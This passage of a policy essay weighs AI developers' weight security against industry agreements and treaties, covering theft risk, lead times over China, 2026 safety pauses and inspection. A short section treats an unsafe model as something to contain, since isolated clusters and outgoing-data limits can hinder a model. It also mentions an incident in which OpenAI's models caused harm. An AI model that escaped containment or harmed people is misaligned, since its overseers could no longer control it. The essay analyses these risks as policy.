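A company can do a lot to improve its security without permission, as Anthropic's recent work shows. Mathur reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research into similar clusters to protect its methods. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write.

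Replacing outside software may not help at first. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a personal essay by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that people find flaws in software by using it. A new internal tool has few users, so it may contain more undiscovered flaws than the popular program it replaces. The author expects AI to help find these flaws, but thinks new tools will remain at a disadvantage for at least a couple of years.

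No company can reach the highest level of protection alone. Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights of a very advanced model if this were its top priority, even after a crash security programme by the company. Bringing the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project. According to *Security*, a group of about 40 people from across the industry is trying to make RAND's top level possible for American developers within three years.

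Needing the US government's help is a much smaller obstacle than needing China's consent, because it doesn't want the models stolen either. Protection below the top level is also useful. As *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues, it reduces the number of groups that could steal a model, and a major state that stole one would probably try to keep it away from terrorists.

### Whether self-interest is enough

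Strict security slows research, so competition discourages it just as it discourages safety testing. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. He argues that if security slowed every American developer by 10%, the country would keep 90% of its progress as an advantage over China, whereas without security it might keep none. But a company that accepts the slowdown while its American rivals don't will fall behind them.

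Anthropic's policy supports him, since the company now argues that some safeguards make sense only if its competitors adopt them too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives one of RAND's security levels as an example. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic's recommendations to the industry name SL4, the second-highest level. So a company that puts more weight on safety than most wants its rivals to commit to strong security before it takes on the cost itself. The same problem stops companies from slowing down alone.

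A company also bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion, and that spending $3 billion a year on security would lower the yearly chance of a theft by ten percentage points. The company would save an average of $1 billion a year, less than the security costs, so it wouldn't pay for it. Society as a whole would save an average of $5 billion a year, so it would want the company to spend the money.

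A theft from one American developer also harms the others, because an outsider needs to rob only one of them to catch up with them all. Suppose five companies have models of similar strength and each has an independent 10% chance of a theft in any year. The chance that thieves get at least one model that year is 41%. If one company makes itself perfectly secure, the chance falls only to 34%, but if all five cut their risk to 2%, it falls below 10%. Zhipu's switch from Fable to models it considered less well protected shows that copiers already look for the weakest target.

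Companies do have a lot to lose. Anthropic's stock market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and much of that would be at risk if competitors had its models. A law could deal with the rest of the problem by holding every developer to the same standard. Amodei proposed one in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It would require developers to protect their weights well, regularly let testers try to break in, and work with the government against the most capable attackers.

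A security standard that binds every leading American developer is itself a shared safety rule. Security strong enough to protect the national lead may not require a treaty with China, but it does require a law or an agreement among the American companies.

### How much of a lead security can keep

Better security slows down only outsiders who would otherwise copy a developer's work. Aschenbrenner thought copying mattered a great deal. He estimated that American developers' secret methods could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power, and predicted that without better security the most important of these methods would reach China within 12 to 24 months.

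IFP's figures can be used to check this. At 3.25 months per doubling of computing power, methods worth ten times the computing power should add about 11 months to the American lead, and methods worth 100 times should add about 22. With the 13 months expected from chips alone, the lead should be two to three years. The actual lead is about seven months, and IFP thinks distillation accounts for only 6.5 months of the difference. The methods may have leaked, as Aschenbrenner feared. But Chinese developers may also have worked them out independently, or the methods may never have been worth so much, and in either case better security would have made little difference.

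Other companies quickly matched OpenAI's o1, and nobody has shown that they stole OpenAI's methods. This suggests that independent work matters. Learning that the approach worked may have been enough to let them catch up.

Aschenbrenner thinks companies can keep secrets if they try. He points to trading firms, which keep theirs even though an employee could reveal the whole business in an hour's conversation, and says that only a few dozen people need to know the details of any one discovery. He also cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1940 persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed their bomb project. However, the far stricter secrecy of the Manhattan Project didn't stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos,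 from passing the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy.

### What developers do with a lead

The pauses of 2026 show that leading developers will give up some of their lead for safety, but so far not much. Anthropic's six-week delay used about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, and OpenAI's 11-day pause used about a twentieth. Anthropic may use more. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

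No American company can use the whole American lead over China by itself, because its nearest competitors are other American companies, often only a few months behind. Keeping secrets from China doesn't slow them down. If Anthropic stopped for seven months, it would probably still be level with the best Chinese developer, but OpenAI would have passed it. To use the full lead, the American companies would all have to slow down together, so they would need the agreement that security was supposed to replace.

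The government may also prefer to use the lead to go faster. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Companies feel the same temptation. METR found that, in the same autumn that Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Amodei thinks a company has more influence on others' safety practices when it is ahead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

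Strict security can also slow the safety research that the lead is supposed to make possible. Much of this research consists of experiments on the newest models, such as training them in different ways or looking for gaps in the monitoring. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, when few people may use those models, researchers wait for permission to run experiments, see fewer results from other teams, and may be unable to export the data they need to study a model's inner workings.

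Suppose security lengthens a lead from six months to nine but slows safety research by a third. Nine months at two-thirds speed produce as much research as six months at full speed, so the developer gains no safety research. If the slowdown is only 10%, it gains the equivalent of about two months at full speed. The essay treats even a large slowdown as worth accepting, given the harm a stolen model could do. But for anyone who values security mainly for the research time it provides, the benefit is only what remains after subtracting the slowdown.

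### Three cases

The argument so far concerns only protection against theft and copying. In some situations, containing models or hardening society's systems matters more.

If an outsider such as ByteDance or a state programme built a model equal to the best American one without copying, only hardening would help, because protecting American weights would make no difference and American developers can't contain a model they don't run. Amodei thinks this case is unlikely as long as the US controls chips. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, he argued in July that China can't build more powerful models than the US without American chips, and that distillation can bring it within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

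But an outsider can be dangerous even if it is behind the leading developers. A model that can help someone make a virus is just as dangerous if it arrives nine months after the first one. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* considers a case in which the first company to build AI as capable as a human protects it perfectly. The author thinks that other Western and perhaps Chinese groups would very likely build their own within a year or two if the first system is built soon. People who rely on security then have to explain either why it would be safe for several groups to have such a system or what would stop the others from building one. The author expects that only strong intervention by the US government could stop them. The US government can close or merge companies on its own territory, but it would need an agreement or force to stop a developer in China.

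A company with perfect security could still train an unsafe model. The Hugging Face attack was a mild version of this case, since OpenAI's models caused harm without being stolen. Containment helps most here, and an isolated network and limits on outgoing data can hinder a model as well as a thief. Aschenbrenner recommends testing dangerous systems on isolated clusters for this reason. But a company can't keep a model isolated once it sells access to it, and containment doesn't change what the model tries to do. A company with perfect security might also misuse its own model.

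Hardening helps in this case too. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, so the victim's defences worked sooner than the developer's.

In the last case, a developer publishes the weights of a capable model. There is nothing left to steal, and nobody can contain the copies, so hardening is again the only kind of security that helps. If the developer would otherwise have copied other companies' models, protecting those models may have delayed the release and given defenders more time. A shared rule could do more by requiring tests before publication.

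Developers disagree about what a rule on open-weight models should say. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and later OpenAI signed a letter in 2026 supporting such models. Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei calls them a public good as long as they have no dangerous capabilities, Hindustan Times reports. Even with better security, the companies would still have to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to publish.

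### Why an agreement needs security

A limit on training doesn't stop anyone from stealing a trained model. Suppose two countries agree that nobody may train above a certain level except at one jointly supervised site. If one of them steals the finished weights from the site, it has the best model in the world for its own use without having exceeded the limit, and inspectors who count its chips will find nothing wrong. The limit would even make theft more attractive, because the thief could no longer legally train an equal model.

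Security also reduces the risk of accepting a limit and the gain from breaking it. In the payoff table for two developers, it raises the cautious developer's payoff of 1 when its rival races and lowers the rival's payoff of 4, because the rival can no longer steal the cautious developer's work and add to it. Amodei's September proposals included stronger protection against theft for a similar reason, since he didn't want a slowdown to let Beijing overtake the US, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

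Inspection is harder to combine with security. If only a few dozen employees may use the weights, each inspector with the same access adds a noticeable risk. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that developers are already not giving embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

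Some security measures would make an inspector's job easier, however. A company that monitors its weights keeps records, and inspectors could use these to check whether anyone had used a model for forbidden work. They could read the records inside the secure area and take out only a short finding. The government facility that IFP proposes for testing weight protection could also test whether such an inspection reveals too much.

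### What secrecy costs

Some measures that stop spies also discourage employees from reporting violations. Aschenbrenner's list includes constant monitoring of staff, much less freedom to leave, and the threat of prison for leaking secrets. An engineer who reported that a project was breaking an agreement could then face the same punishment as a spy. A law could allow staff to report to an approved inspector, but a government that had ordered the violation would have little reason to respect that law.

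Secrecy can also make rivals more suspicious. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national security makes a dangerous race more likely. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who blamed the failure to remove the great threats of the 20th century on governments that put national defence before the safety of humanity. The criticism is reasonable, but American rhetoric is only part of the cause. In 2017, China had already set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

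How a government combines security with other policies may matter more than security itself. Amodei proposed in June that democracies form a coalition to share chips, deny them to adversaries and admit new members that meet its standards. After his September essay, China's *Global Times* accused him of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

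Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed coalition can't verify what happens outside it, where some of the worst risks may be. He adds that countries are less likely to follow rules they didn't help write. He also points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends.

Ryan accepts that verification is difficult. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation. American officials said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. AI developers and their governments would have at least as much to hide, so Ryan wants work on inspection methods to begin early.

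Protecting weights doesn't have to cause much of this distrust. A company can do it and still publish its safety tests, report its accidents and say when it plans to train the next model. Secrecy about research progress causes more distrust, because a rival that can't see the leader's progress may assume the leader is far ahead. But a leader that fears others will copy its methods wants to hide its progress most of all.

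### The two routes compared

| | Security | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks or months for many repairs; years for protection against the most capable states | Weeks for a pledge; probably years for a treaty with inspections |
| Cost | Staff, equipment and slower research, including safety research | Slower progress for everyone bound by it, and some secrets shown to inspectors |
| Dependence on others | Little for basic measures; government and suppliers for the highest level; other leading developers to protect a national lead | Every developer that could build a dangerous model, or enough control over chips to stop those that refuse |
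| Risks covered | Theft and copying; escapes and cyberattacks if developers also contain their models and others harden their systems | Racing, unsafe training and dangerous releases by members, if the rules cover them and somebody checks |

Improving security benefits a company even if no others do the same, because its models become harder to steal, whereas a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. This is a good reason to begin with security, but not to delay negotiations until that work is finished. Protection against the most capable states and a treaty with inspections would both take years, and each would be easier to design if its designers knew what the other required.
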